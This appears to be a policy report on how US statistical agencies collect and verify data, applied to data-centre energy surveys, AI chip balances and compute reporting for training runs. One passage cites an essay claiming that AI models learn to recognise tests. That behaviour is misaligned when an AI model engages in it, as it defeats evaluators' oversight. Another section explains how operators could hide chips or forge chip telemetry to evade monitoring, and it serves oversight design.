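### Random noise and differential privacy

Noise means small random changes an agency makes to its figures so that subtraction no longer gives a reliable answer. In one common method, the agency multiplies each company's answer by a secret factor, perhaps close to 0.9 or 1.1, before adding the answers up. The increases and decreases mostly cancel out in a total from hundreds of similar companies, but they may not when two companies dominate. If the developers with 50 and 40 units both get a factor of 1.1, the regional total would be about 9 units too high.

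Adding noise lets the agency fill every cell of a table, so it doesn't have to hide four figures to protect one. But users may mistake small differences between noisy figures for real ones, and the errors are largest where a few companies dominate.

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise to add. It compares two versions of the data that are identical except that one leaves out a particular company. A method is differentially private if any published result is almost equally likely under both versions. More exactly, the probability of a result under one version can be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, where e is about 2.718 and the agency chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The guarantee holds however much a rival already knows from other sources, which is an advantage over the p-percent rule in an industry that outsiders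 watch closely.

For a simple total, the usual method adds noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one company could change the total. Suppose the true total is 100 units, a developer could have up to 50, and ε is 1. The average error is then 50 units, and the published figure would be off by more than that over a third of the time. Raising ε to 10 would cut the average error to 5 units, but a result could then be about 22,000 times more likely under one version of a company's data than under another, which is hardly a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy works much better for counting people, because one person changes a count by only 1. It could suit a survey of how many businesses use AI, where each business also counts once.

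The EIA's standard lists adding noise to figures as an alternative to withholding them, but offices that want to do this are to consult the head of statistical methods first. The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise does not apply to the EIA, which is part of another department. A Census Bureau survey of AI use would have to use other methods while the ban lasts, even though noise does the least damage to business counts.

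### Supervised access for researchers

Some questions can be answered only with data from individual companies. For example, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used data from the EIA's monthly refinery report to study whether economic motives affected refinery outages. A national total could not have shown whether the companies with more outages also earned more.

A 2018 law required OMB to set up a standard process for researchers and public bodies to apply for confidential data held by federal statistical agencies. Applicants use a single website to describe their research question, methods and expected results, and must explain why public data would not be enough. The agency that holds the data can approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. After approval, applicants must still meet the agency's own security requirements before they get access.

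The EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) proposes that researchers work at the agency's Washington headquarters as its temporary agents. Their employer would sign a data access agreement. Like the agency's contractors, each team member would take CIPSEA training and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would also have them affirm that they are US citizens. The EIA expects about 20 applicants a year and estimates that each will spend five hours on this paperwork, in addition to the original application. The first notice drew no comments, and the agency sent the plan to OMB for clearance in February 2026.

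Even these strict rules would not remove every objection. In Bournazian's interviews, 39 per cent of participants had concerns about the EIA sharing their data with university researchers, compared with 26 per cent for other federal agencies. This is surprising, since a federal agency might use the data to fine them. The most common worry was that researchers would misuse the data to support a private agenda against the industry. Some participants also asked whether researchers would face penalties, which they would as agents of the EIA.

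The EIA also reviews researchers' papers for accidental disclosures before publication. This protects companies, but an AI agency would need to limit the review to confidentiality so that it could not be used to block unwelcome findings. The citizenship rule would exclude many people who study AI, and the need to work in Washington would put off others. With only five developers in the data, even a paper that names none of them may let readers match each result to a company. Supervised access would probably be more useful for surveys of data centres or of businesses that use AI, which have far more respondents.

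## How false or missing answers are found

A company may report a wrong figure because someone misread the question, sent the wrong file or lied. The 1974 energy law allows inspections, but the EIA does most of its routine checking without them. Software flags odd answers, and analysts contact the companies that gave them.

### Flags, call-backs and estimates

The EIA's standards say these automatic checks should test whether an answer is complete, falls within a plausible range, adds up correctly, uses valid codes and agrees with the company's other answers and with outside sources. For example, a refinery would fail a consistency check if it reported 80,000 barrels in storage at the end of one month and 50,000 at the start of the next. Staff must keep a record of every contact with a company. For the most important checks, they also count how many flags led to a changed answer, which helps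 them drop checks that only waste time.

Some errors show up only in the totals. According to the EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2022), analysts add up the answers and compare the totals with imports, stock changes and earlier months. If a total looks wrong, they check the individual forms and sometimes contact the companies.

Missing answers are a small problem for the monthly petroleum surveys, where response rates are usually 99 to 100 per cent. When a refinery doesn't file, the EIA can reuse its figure from the previous month, unless it knows of a reason not to, such as a shutdown. It usually makes no estimate for a missing import report, because many importers have nothing to report in a given month. For its weekly surveys it uses a weighted average of a company's recent answers:

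estimate = α × last week's answer + (1 − α) × earlier average

The EIA chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each survey and product. If α is 0.6, last week's answer was 100, and the earlier average was 80, the estimate is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92.

The weekly surveys also leave out the smallest companies. The EIA adds companies to the sample, largest first, until the sample covers about 90 per cent of the volume. It then assumes that the rest of the industry's volume has changed by the same proportion as the sample's. If the sampled companies held 90 of the industry's 100 units in the last monthly survey and now hold 99, the EIA estimates a total of 110.

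Both methods work well for refineries, which rarely change much in a week, but they would work badly for AI. A developer that opened a huge data centre and failed to file that month would appear not to have grown, and a new company could buy thousands of chips before it entered the sample. An AI agency would do better to survey every large chip owner and follow up on each missing answer.

### The gas storage error of November 2004

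Every Monday, companies that store natural gas underground tell the EIA how much they held the previous Friday. On 22 November 2004, a clerk at the energy company Dominion sent the wrong file. Dominion (2004) later explained that it was a copy of a report from September, when the company had held about 30 billion cubic feet less gas.

The EIA published its national figures two days later, a day early because of Thanksgiving. It reported that 49 billion cubic feet had left storage in a week, far more than traders expected. According to *Natural gas prices surge ahead of holiday* (Fletcher, 2004), the price of gas for December delivery rose by $1.18 to $7.98 per thousand cubic feet. That is a rise of about 17 per cent, though the error may not explain all of it.

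The EIA asked Dominion that same day to confirm its figures, and the company sent the right report within 30 minutes. But the EIA had already published the national figures. Its policy was to hold corrections until the next scheduled report, so it published the correction on 2 December, eight days after the error. In the meantime, a Dominion employee who did not know about the mix-up told a trade newsletter that the company's numbers were correct.

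An EIA notice of January 2005 records a correction of 32 billion cubic feet, so the true withdrawal was about 17 billion. The error was about 1 per cent of all the gas in storage, but it nearly tripled the reported weekly change, which was the figure traders cared about.

Simple checks could have caught the error. Software could have rejected the old report because it carried a September date. Dominion had also posted the correct storage levels for its pipeline subsidiary on a public website the day it sent the wrong file. The company later arranged for a manager to send each report and a second, more senior manager to verify it with the EIA.

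The EIA changed its policy on corrections too. Of the 26 parties that commented, 21 wanted important corrections published before the next weekly report. The EIA worried that an announcement at a random hour would favour whoever was watching its website. Under its *New Energy Information Administration Policy for the Unscheduled Release of Revisions* (2005), the EIA gives notice of any correction of at least 10 billion cubic feet at 1pm and publishes it at 2pm. It had never needed to do this by November 2024, according to its *Weekly Natural Gas Storage Report Performance Evaluation for 2020 through 2022* (2024). An official count of AI chips could move the share prices of chip makers and their customers, so an AI agency would need a similar rule for urgent corrections.

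Dominion said the wrong file was an honest mistake. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, found that some of the company's traders had earlier knowingly given false information about gas trades to publications that report prices, from at least December 2000 to November 2002. Dominion paid $4.25 million to settle the case, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 5233-06*. A date check won't catch someone who invents plausible numbers. To catch them, an agency needs a report on the same goods from someone else, ideally someone with no reason to tell the same lie.

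### The crude oil balance

The EIA has such reports for crude oil. State and federal agencies supply figures on production and exports, importers report what they bring in, and refiners report what they process. All the oil that enters the system should either leave it or end up in storage, so supply should equal use.

The EIA's counts of crude oil supply and use never quite match. In November 2025, refineries, exports and additions to storage accounted for about 617 million barrels, but known sources supplied about 607 million. The EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* lists the difference, 10.5 million barrels, as an "adjustment". A positive adjustment means that the EIA has counted too little supply, too much use, or both. Publishing the gap lets outsiders judge how consistent the figures are.

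In 2022 the adjustment averaged 786,000 barrels a day, the largest annual figure in records going back to 1973. Kelly (2023) reported in *EIA blames crude oil blending, under-reported output* that a single weekly adjustment reached about 2.27 million barrels a day in early 2023. The EIA spent 90 days looking for the causes and described two in *This Week In Petroleum* (2023).

One cause was double counting. Companies blend light liquids such as natural gasoline into crude oil and sell the mixture as crude. They could legally export a cargo as crude oil even if 49 per cent of it was something else. The EIA was counting those liquids as fuel that Americans had consumed, and then counting them again when the mixture reached a refinery or left the country. The other cause was field condensate, a light liquid that collects in the pipes leading from gas wells. Companies were adding it to crude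 oil, but the EIA did not ask about it in any survey.

The EIA attributed the gap to categories that no longer matched what the industry did and to a question it had left out, not to companies lying. The gap had been growing for years before the EIA explained it.

The EIA fixed the double counting without adding survey questions. In August 2023 it began publishing a new line for blended liquids, called transfers to crude oil supply. Asking about condensate took longer, because the EIA had to design and test the question and get OMB's approval. It planned to publish the first answers in early 2024. It estimated that the two changes together would have cut the 2022 gap by about 500,000 barrels a day, leaving more than a third of it unexplained.

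The new accounting did not immediately reassure traders. The weekly adjustment for the start of December 2023 was minus 1.42 million barrels a day, the largest negative adjustment on record. Matt Smith, an analyst at the data firm Kpler, said the market had been "losing faith in the weekly data" and that the change had added to the confusion, according to BOE Report's *The US EIA's crude accounting issue hasn't gone away despite changes* (2023). The EIA advises people to use the weekly figures for trends and to compare them with the monthly ones, which it checks more thoroughly.

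The annual adjustment is now much smaller, largely because the EIA added a line for transfers. In a July 2026 table, the EIA put the average adjustment for 2025 at minus 10,000 barrels a day. Without the 670,000 barrels a day counted as transfers, the gap would have been nearly as large as in 2022. The EIA had good grounds for the new line, since the blended liquids have little other use. Still, an agency can shrink almost any gap by assigning it to a new category, so it should publish its evidence for each one. Monthly errors also partly cancel out over a year. The adjustment was minus 15.4 million barrels in September 2025 and plus 10.5 million in November.

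### A balance for AI chips

An AI agency could draw up the same kind of balance for chips. Suppose chip makers and importers supply a country with 1,000,000 AI chips in one year. Data centres report installing 800,000 of them, customs records show 100,000 exported, warehouses hold 40,000, and owners have retired 10,000.

1,000,000 − 800,000 − 100,000 − 40,000 − 10,000 = 50,000 missing

The missing chips might be in a secret data centre, smuggled abroad, or simply in transit. If suppliers ship chips evenly through the year and each one spends 18 days on a lorry or waiting for installation, about 50,000 will be in transit at any time. As with crude oil, the agency should check its own definitions before it suspects anyone of hiding chips.

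A balance can also add up when a company's report is false. A company could hide 50,000 chips by reporting them as retired, and the gap would disappear. To catch this, the agency would need evidence from another party, such as the recycler that supposedly took them. It could also compare the chip makers' customer lists with what each customer reports. If a maker sold a company 60,000 chips and the company reports 40,000, the agency knows which company to contact, which it could not learn from a national gap of 20,000.

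With the same chip speed and 40 per cent use as in the earlier training example, 50,000 chips could do a great deal in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

That is enough for a training run above some governments' reporting thresholds. The chips would draw about 70 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of servers and cooling.

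These figures roughly fit Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Its successor, the B200, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same numerical precision and needs roughly 2 kilowatts on the same basis. If the 50,000 missing chips were B200s, the missing compute would rise to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations and the power to 100 megawatts. The original run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would need only about 22,000 B200s and 45 megawatts. Newer designs are faster still, so a training run of a given size becomes harder to spot from its electricity use. The agency would also have to balance its count of each chip model separately, because losing track of 50,000 chips matters much more if they are new.

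Electricity records could still reveal many false or missing answers. A utility is unlikely to miss a new customer drawing 70 megawatts, a tenth of what the Rockdale Bitcoin mine could draw. Suppose a data centre reports 100,000 H100s, which should need about 140 megawatts, but its meter shows 210. The extra 70 could be powering unreported chips, but it could also be going to inefficient cooling or other equipment, so the agency would have to ask.

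The check works much less well on national totals. The 800,000 reported chips would draw about 1,120 megawatts, so an error of just over 6 per cent in the assumed power per chip would account for the missing 70 megawatts. An owner could also split the unreported chips among 20 ordinary data centres, adding only 3.5 megawatts to each, or generate its own electricity.

National statistics can tolerate errors that would be serious for anyone looking for a particular training run. The EIA's weekly gas storage survey is very accurate by statistical standards, differing from the fuller monthly survey by an average of 0.5 per cent from 2020 to 2022. A chip count that accurate could still miss 5,000 chips out of 1,000,000. Over 90 days, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for a large training run. A regulator looking for an undeclared model could not ignore that many chips,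 though someone planning the electricity grid could. If the CIPSEA pledge covered a suspicious answer, the agency also could not pass it to that regulator.

### When companies adapt to the measure

A company can also answer every question truthfully but change its behaviour to improve the answers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* traces this idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start to aim for the measure. Volkswagen's engineers went further and wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over.

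According to the essay, AI evaluations will inevitably decay in this way, partly because models can learn to recognise tests without being told to. Chip counts are less vulnerable, since a chip cannot act to avoid being counted and draws power regardless of who is counting. The definitions are easier to exploit. If a rule counted only the operations in the final training run, a developer could do more of the work beforehand, for example by using one model to write training data for another, and might then report that work as ordinary use of a finished model.

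Comparing the chip time a developer reports with the total it has available would catch some false or missing answers. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it reports 120 million for training, 60 million for serving users and 16 million idle, then 20 million are missing. But if it reports 50 million hours of training as serving users, the total stays the same and the comparison would not detect the error.

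Keeping statistics separate from regulation would not help much here if a regulator also asked about the same training run. A developer that had told the regulator its run was below a legal threshold would probably not give the statisticians a higher number, even if they firmly promised confidentiality.

The essay recommends using several measures that constrain one another and giving evaluation frameworks an expiry date. For AI, a reasonable set would be operations, chip-hours and electricity, because a false figure for one would have to be consistent with the other two. US federal surveys already have a similar time limit, since an agency must renew OMB's approval at least every three years. The agency could use each renewal to check whether its definitions still match how developers build models.

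### Measuring AI workloads directly

An agency could try to measure what a developer's chips are doing instead of asking the developer. AI chips already record their temperature, power draw, clock speed, memory use and data transfers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings, taken once a second, to tell training apart from other work. The method needs no access to the model or its training data and does not slow the chips. It identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across different hardware when the operator cooperated.

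Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if hidden training were rare. Suppose an agency screened 1,000 jobs, of which 10 were training runs, and the method was equally reliable for both kinds. It would probably flag all 10 training runs, along with about 18 other jobs. A statistician may accept those false alarms, since they only mean making some more calls, but a flag would be a poor basis for an accusation.

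The bigger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so it could forge them or replay a recording from a quieter week. There is currently no reliable way to detect this. Engineers have proposed tamper-resistant hardware to authenticate the readings, but an agency could not yet rely on it.

Researchers are also studying probes that pick up the electromagnetic signals chips give off. An operator would have to change the computation itself to disguise these signals, which would probably make it much slower. But researchers have used the same signals to reconstruct a model's architecture, so a probe could collect more trade secrets than any survey form. An agency could start by testing probes on publicly funded computing clusters, whose operators have fewer secrets to protect and can say exactly what each job was.

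## What statistical agencies are starting to collect about AI

Statistical agencies have started with the AI data most similar to what they already collect. The EIA is preparing to measure how much electricity data centres use, and the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI.

### The voluntary pilots

In its first attempt to survey data centres, a voluntary pilot, the EIA approached 50 facilities and got answers from nine. An 18 per cent response rate would be poor in any survey, and it is worse in an industry where one large site can use as much power as hundreds of small ones.

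National figures therefore still come from models. The usual estimate is that data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) takes this figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The EIA also models servers' electricity use. It estimates that servers used 7 per cent of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use between 446 and 818 terawatt-hours in 2050. The top of that range assumes that companies install more servers and that each one draws more power. A good survey would give these projections a measured starting point, though it could not show which assumption about 2050 is right.

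On 25 March 2026 the EIA began three new pilots, again voluntary. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and it asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). It sent a web questionnaire to companies in the two states and interviewed those around the capital in person. The EIA was now approaching companies instead of individual facilities, as it had in its survey of cryptocurrency miners.

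The pilots could not have been compulsory. The EIA ran them under a generic clearance, a standing approval from OMB that lets an agency test questions without seeking permission for each test, and this one requires that answers be voluntary. In the Department of Energy letter to Senator Warren, dated 9 April, the EIA's Administrator, Tristan Abbey, listed the topics:

- yearly electricity use, and any power generated on site
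- the type of data centre, its floor area and the year of construction
- the servers and the cooling system
- power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses

Estimating compute from a site's electricity use requires knowing how much of that electricity went to computing, which can be calculated from the ratio of total use to computing use. If a site uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and its ratio is 1.25, then 80 gigawatt-hours went to computing and the rest mostly to cooling and power losses.

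Each company got only some of the questions, to reduce the work of responding. Abbey wrote that the results would not be official statistics, though the EIA could use them in research reports. He planned a second round in at least three more states, with a revised questionnaire, and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. In late November Voltgrid News could find no published results from the 2026 pilots, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies answered more readily than the 50 facilities had.

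### What Warren and Hawley asked for

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the EIA on the day the pilots began to support a mandatory yearly survey. Their letter cited the EIA's forecast that data centres were driving the strongest four-year period of growth in US electricity demand since 2000, and an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres would account for roughly half of the growth in US demand from 2025 to 2030. The senators wanted the data for planning and for policies to stop large companies from pushing up families' electricity bills.

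Abbey replied that the EIA "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey once it had evaluated the pilots. Six days later the senator's office issued a press release, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The title was an overstatement, because the EIA had only stated a plan, which still had to go through public comment and OMB, and Abbey had been talking about a data centre survey since December 2025. The senators did get the agency to say publicly, for the first time according to the release, that the survey would be mandatory.

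The release also says the information is needed to "hold data center companies accountable", which includes checking that large technology companies keep their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. A statistical agency would have trouble with this reason, because checking whether a particular company kept a promise is a nonstatistical purpose.

### Form EIA-872

The EIA published its proposal for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. The survey would go out once a year to every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. That is enough power for roughly 700 H100 chips, so the survey would also cover sites far smaller than those that train frontier models.

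According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, the EIA defines a data centre as a separate building, or a clearly marked-off part of one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling also counts. The definition leaves open whether the landlord or the tenant of a rented data centre should respond to the agency.

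In the notice, the EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, this would cost the industry $1,158,268 a year, or about $827 per response. By comparison, a refiner spends about 48 hours a year on its monthly report.

The notice does not state whether companies would have to answer, according to Voltgrid News. Abbey's April letter is the best evidence that they would, and TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) also treats the plan as mandatory. The EIA has the legal power to require answers, since the 1974 law covers major energy consumers. Its promise of CIPSEA protection is not evidence either way, because the agency already runs compulsory surveys under that pledge, such as the weekly one on gas storage. The Paperwork Reduction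 Act requires an agency to tell respondents whether they must answer, so the final form will have to include this. It would have been better to include it in the notice too, because companies deciding whether to object to 8.7 hours of work would want to know if they can decline.

The notice doesn't list the questions either. It says only that the survey would cover energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Neither that description nor the pilots' topics separate AI from other computing, let alone training from the everyday use of finished models. The question about the type of data centre might help a little, and the questions about servers might help more if they distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors. But even a count of AI chips would not separate training from use. Maksimov had asked Congress for that split, and the EIA could still add it,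 because the comment period runs until 26 January 2027.

The EIA must then finish the clearance process, so the first forms are unlikely to go out before spring. The survey would ask about the previous calendar year. Even if all goes well, the first official count of data centres' electricity use will cover 2026 and appear in late 2027 at the earliest. That is slow for AI, though quick for the EIA, which has until now surveyed commercial buildings only every few years and is moving to yearly collection.

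### Utilities will report too

Four days after the EIA's notice, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about faster permits for energy projects. The Act also addresses the same question as the notice, but from the electricity supplier's side. It requires the EIA to change Form EIA-861, its yearly survey of electricity companies, to cover computing sites, as 商傳媒 reports. According to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, utilities would have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

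This became law on 3 December, when the President signed the bill (*President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). The EIA still has to write the new questions and get them through clearance.

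The change is valuable for checking because the EIA would have two reports on the same electricity from companies with different interests, as it already has for crude oil but has lacked for data centres. Suppose data centres report using 250 terawatt-hours in a year, including 30 they generated themselves, while utilities report selling them 200. The missing 20 might have been bought from a seller not on the list of utilities, or used at sites that a utility had classed as offices.

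The change also weakens the secrecy that Form EIA-872 offers, because the EIA does not apply disclosure limitation to utilities' sales on Form EIA-861. If a rural utility sold 600 gigawatt-hours a year to its only data centre and the EIA published that line, anyone in the county could tell whose electricity it was. A competitor could divide the figure by the 8,760 hours in a year to get an average draw of about 68 megawatts, then use that to estimate the number of chips. The operator would have reported the same fact to the EIA on Form EIA-872 under a pledge backed by prison sentences. Unless the EIA protects the new line on the utilities' form, that pledge will give much less protection to companies whose sites dominate a small utility's sales.

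The Act gives companies a new reason to care how a utility classifies them, because it directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, says data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy. Some owners will therefore argue that their building is not a data centre, and statisticians may have to use a definition that is in legal dispute elsewhere.

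### Planners, senators and the industry's objections

Grid planners have the strongest case for compulsory data. Maksimov argues that without reliable figures they have to plan conservatively, which raises consumers' bills and uses power plants inefficiently. That is plausible, since underestimating demand risks blackouts and overestimating it means paying for capacity nobody uses.

But planners need figures for particular sites, including ones not yet built. In October 2026, the Department of Energy argued to federal regulators that continuously tracking whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

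PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, has gone further. In July it proposed a registry of large electricity users, who could lose power during shortages under the plan, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities list customers of 50 megawatts or more. A separate body that sets reliability standards has proposed rules for data centres of the same size.

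A registry of this kind does what the senators wanted, because officials can look up a named site and act on what they find. The EIA's survey cannot do this if the agency keeps its CIPSEA pledge. It would show Warren and Hawley how much electricity the industry uses, and perhaps how that varies by region, but not whether one company had paid its share. This division of work seems reasonable, since the registry covers the few hundred megawatts that might overload a local grid, and the survey covers the many smaller sites that no regulator needs to watch individually. Congress could still undermine this arrangement by demanding that the EIA hand over the survey responses. At least one proposal, a Senate bill on data centres' energy and water use, avoids this. It would have officials publish yearly regional totals, and the effects on consumers' rates, from reports that contain only anonymised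 and aggregated information.

The industry's complaint about burden looks weak on the EIA's figures. A data centre running at a steady 1 megawatt uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year. At $80 a megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $700,000, so $827 of paperwork would add roughly 0.1 per cent, and far less for a large site. The EIA badly underestimated the burden of its cryptocurrency survey, but this time it has tested its questions on companies and asked for comments first. Operators have until late January to dispute the 8.7-hour estimate.

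Trade secrets are a better objection. Rivals can often learn a site's maximum power demand from permits or from the air, but not how much of that power the operator uses, which would show them how busy the chips are. Server counts would reveal even more. The CIPSEA pledge addresses most of this concern for the EIA's own survey, but not for the utilities' form or the registries, where companies have more reason to press for protection.

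### Texas and the European Union

The EIA is not alone in getting few replies. When Texas surveyed data centres about the water they use, most of them ignored it.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report once a year to a European database. That threshold is half the one proposed for the EIA's survey. The directive exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection. Operators report their floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, the heat they reuse and the share of their energy that is renewable. The first reports were due in September 2024.

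The directive required operators to make their data public, except for trade secrets. Under the detailed rules that followed, however, authorities must keep the database's figures for individual sites confidential, and the public sees only totals. Europe has therefore ended up close to the arrangement that the EIA is proposing.

Compulsion alone did not produce a complete count, because many operators missed the first round. A directive also leaves penalties to each member state, so the pressure to report depends on the country. The EIA would have one national penalty and could seek a court order, which should help if it still has enough staff to follow up with companies that don't respond. Europe's questions cover how efficiently a data centre runs but, like the American ones, not how much of its work is AI.

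### Business use of AI

The Census Bureau began asking firms about AI before the EIA began surveying data centres. Its Annual Business Survey, which firms must answer by law, included questions about AI in 2018. Fewer than 6 per cent of firms used any of the listed technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition. Weighted by employment, the figure was just over 18 per cent, because large firms were much more likely to use them. The unweighted figure is more useful for studying how AI spreads among small businesses, while the weighted one is more relevant to concerns about jobs.

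A yearly survey is too slow for a technology that changes this fast, so in September 2023 the bureau added AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is voluntary and produces new figures every two weeks. It asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent at first to 5.4 per cent by February 2024 and roughly 10 per cent in the autumn of 2025.

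The bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements now counts as a user, which it might not have before. The share jumped to around 17 per cent. Most of that rise must come from the wording, since firms did not nearly double their use of AI in a few weeks. The new question is probably better, because much office work does not directly produce goods or services. But anyone who plots the whole series as a single line will see a boom at the end of 2025 that did not happen. The bureau could have avoided this by putting each question to half the sample for a few months and publishing both results.

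### Job losses

Senators Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many jobs they had left unfilled and how many workers they were retraining. The department could extend the requirement to some private companies, and it would publish summaries of the reports.

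Employers can't measure how many jobs they cut because of AI the way a refinery can measure how much oil is in a tank. Suppose a call centre introduces a chatbot in the same year that it loses a large client, and 60 people leave and are not replaced. The company could honestly report 60 jobs lost to AI, none, or any number in between. It may credit AI to look modern to investors, or blame the lost client to avoid bad publicity. Even if a legal penalty made every company return the form, their figures would not be comparable.

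Warner's other bill, the Workforce Transparency Act with Senator Ted Budd, relies on aggregated data, so it depends less on each employer's judgment. Statisticians could reduce that dependence further by asking employers only for things they can count, such as headcount in each occupation and which tasks they have given to AI, and then comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The Census Bureau is well placed to try this because it already holds payroll records for many of the firms that answer its questions about AI. Employers would not have to judge AI's effects themselves, though the comparison would still be imperfect because firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest in other ways.

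## Reporting compute and training runs to regulators

Governments that want to know which company is about to train an unusually large model have mostly relied on regulators and security agencies, which ask for reports that identify the developer. Officials would not learn this from Form EIA-872 or the Census Bureau's surveys.

### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. They had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had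 to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, who had to report its location and total computing power.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore set thresholds in arithmetic operations, which would apply until the Commerce Secretary defined others:

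- 10^26 operations to train most models
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences
- 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, if its machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits a second

A cluster needs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, to reach the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, it would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer with 20,000 of the same chips could do the same run in about 145 days and would have to report the run but not the cluster. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen.

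The order also told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules for cloud providers under a separate law on economic emergencies. The rules would have required US providers to report any foreign customer that rented their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The government would then have learned of these training runs from the provider, which had less reason than the customer to hide them.

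### Industry surveys under the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly allows this for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

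The Commerce Department was already using this power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also enforces export controls, surveys industries that matter to the armed forces at the request of agencies such as the Defense Department and NASA. Most of these surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The government uses the answers to compare companies' performance and to notice when the country is losing the ability to make something. The questions resemble the EIA's, but the agency that requests a survey can add a few of its own.

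BIS treats the answers as confidential under section 705 of the Act, so the government may not publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. This should protect a company from its competitors about as well as the CIPSEA pledge does. It offers less protection from the government, because it restricts only disclosure, while CIPSEA also restricts how officials may use the answers. The President can lift the protection and may also be the person who most wants to use the answers.

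Lawyers questioned whether the Act covered AI safety. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* examined the Act's scope and the order's constitutional basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the order arose from broad concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while its reporting rules relied on a Cold War defence law.

In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department argued that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many US companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable. This is a good reason to count developers and clusters but a less obvious one to ask whether a model can copy itself, although the department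 said it also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who misuse AI. The EIA had used similar reasoning to ask Bitcoin miners about their computing power.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

BIS sent its first mandatory AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. OMB approved the EIA's survey of cryptocurrency miners on the same day. The EIA dropped that survey after a lawsuit, but no AI developer appears to have sued over the BIS survey.

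That September, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports. A developer would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS would send back detailed questions, which the developer would have to answer within 30 days. The developer would get 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

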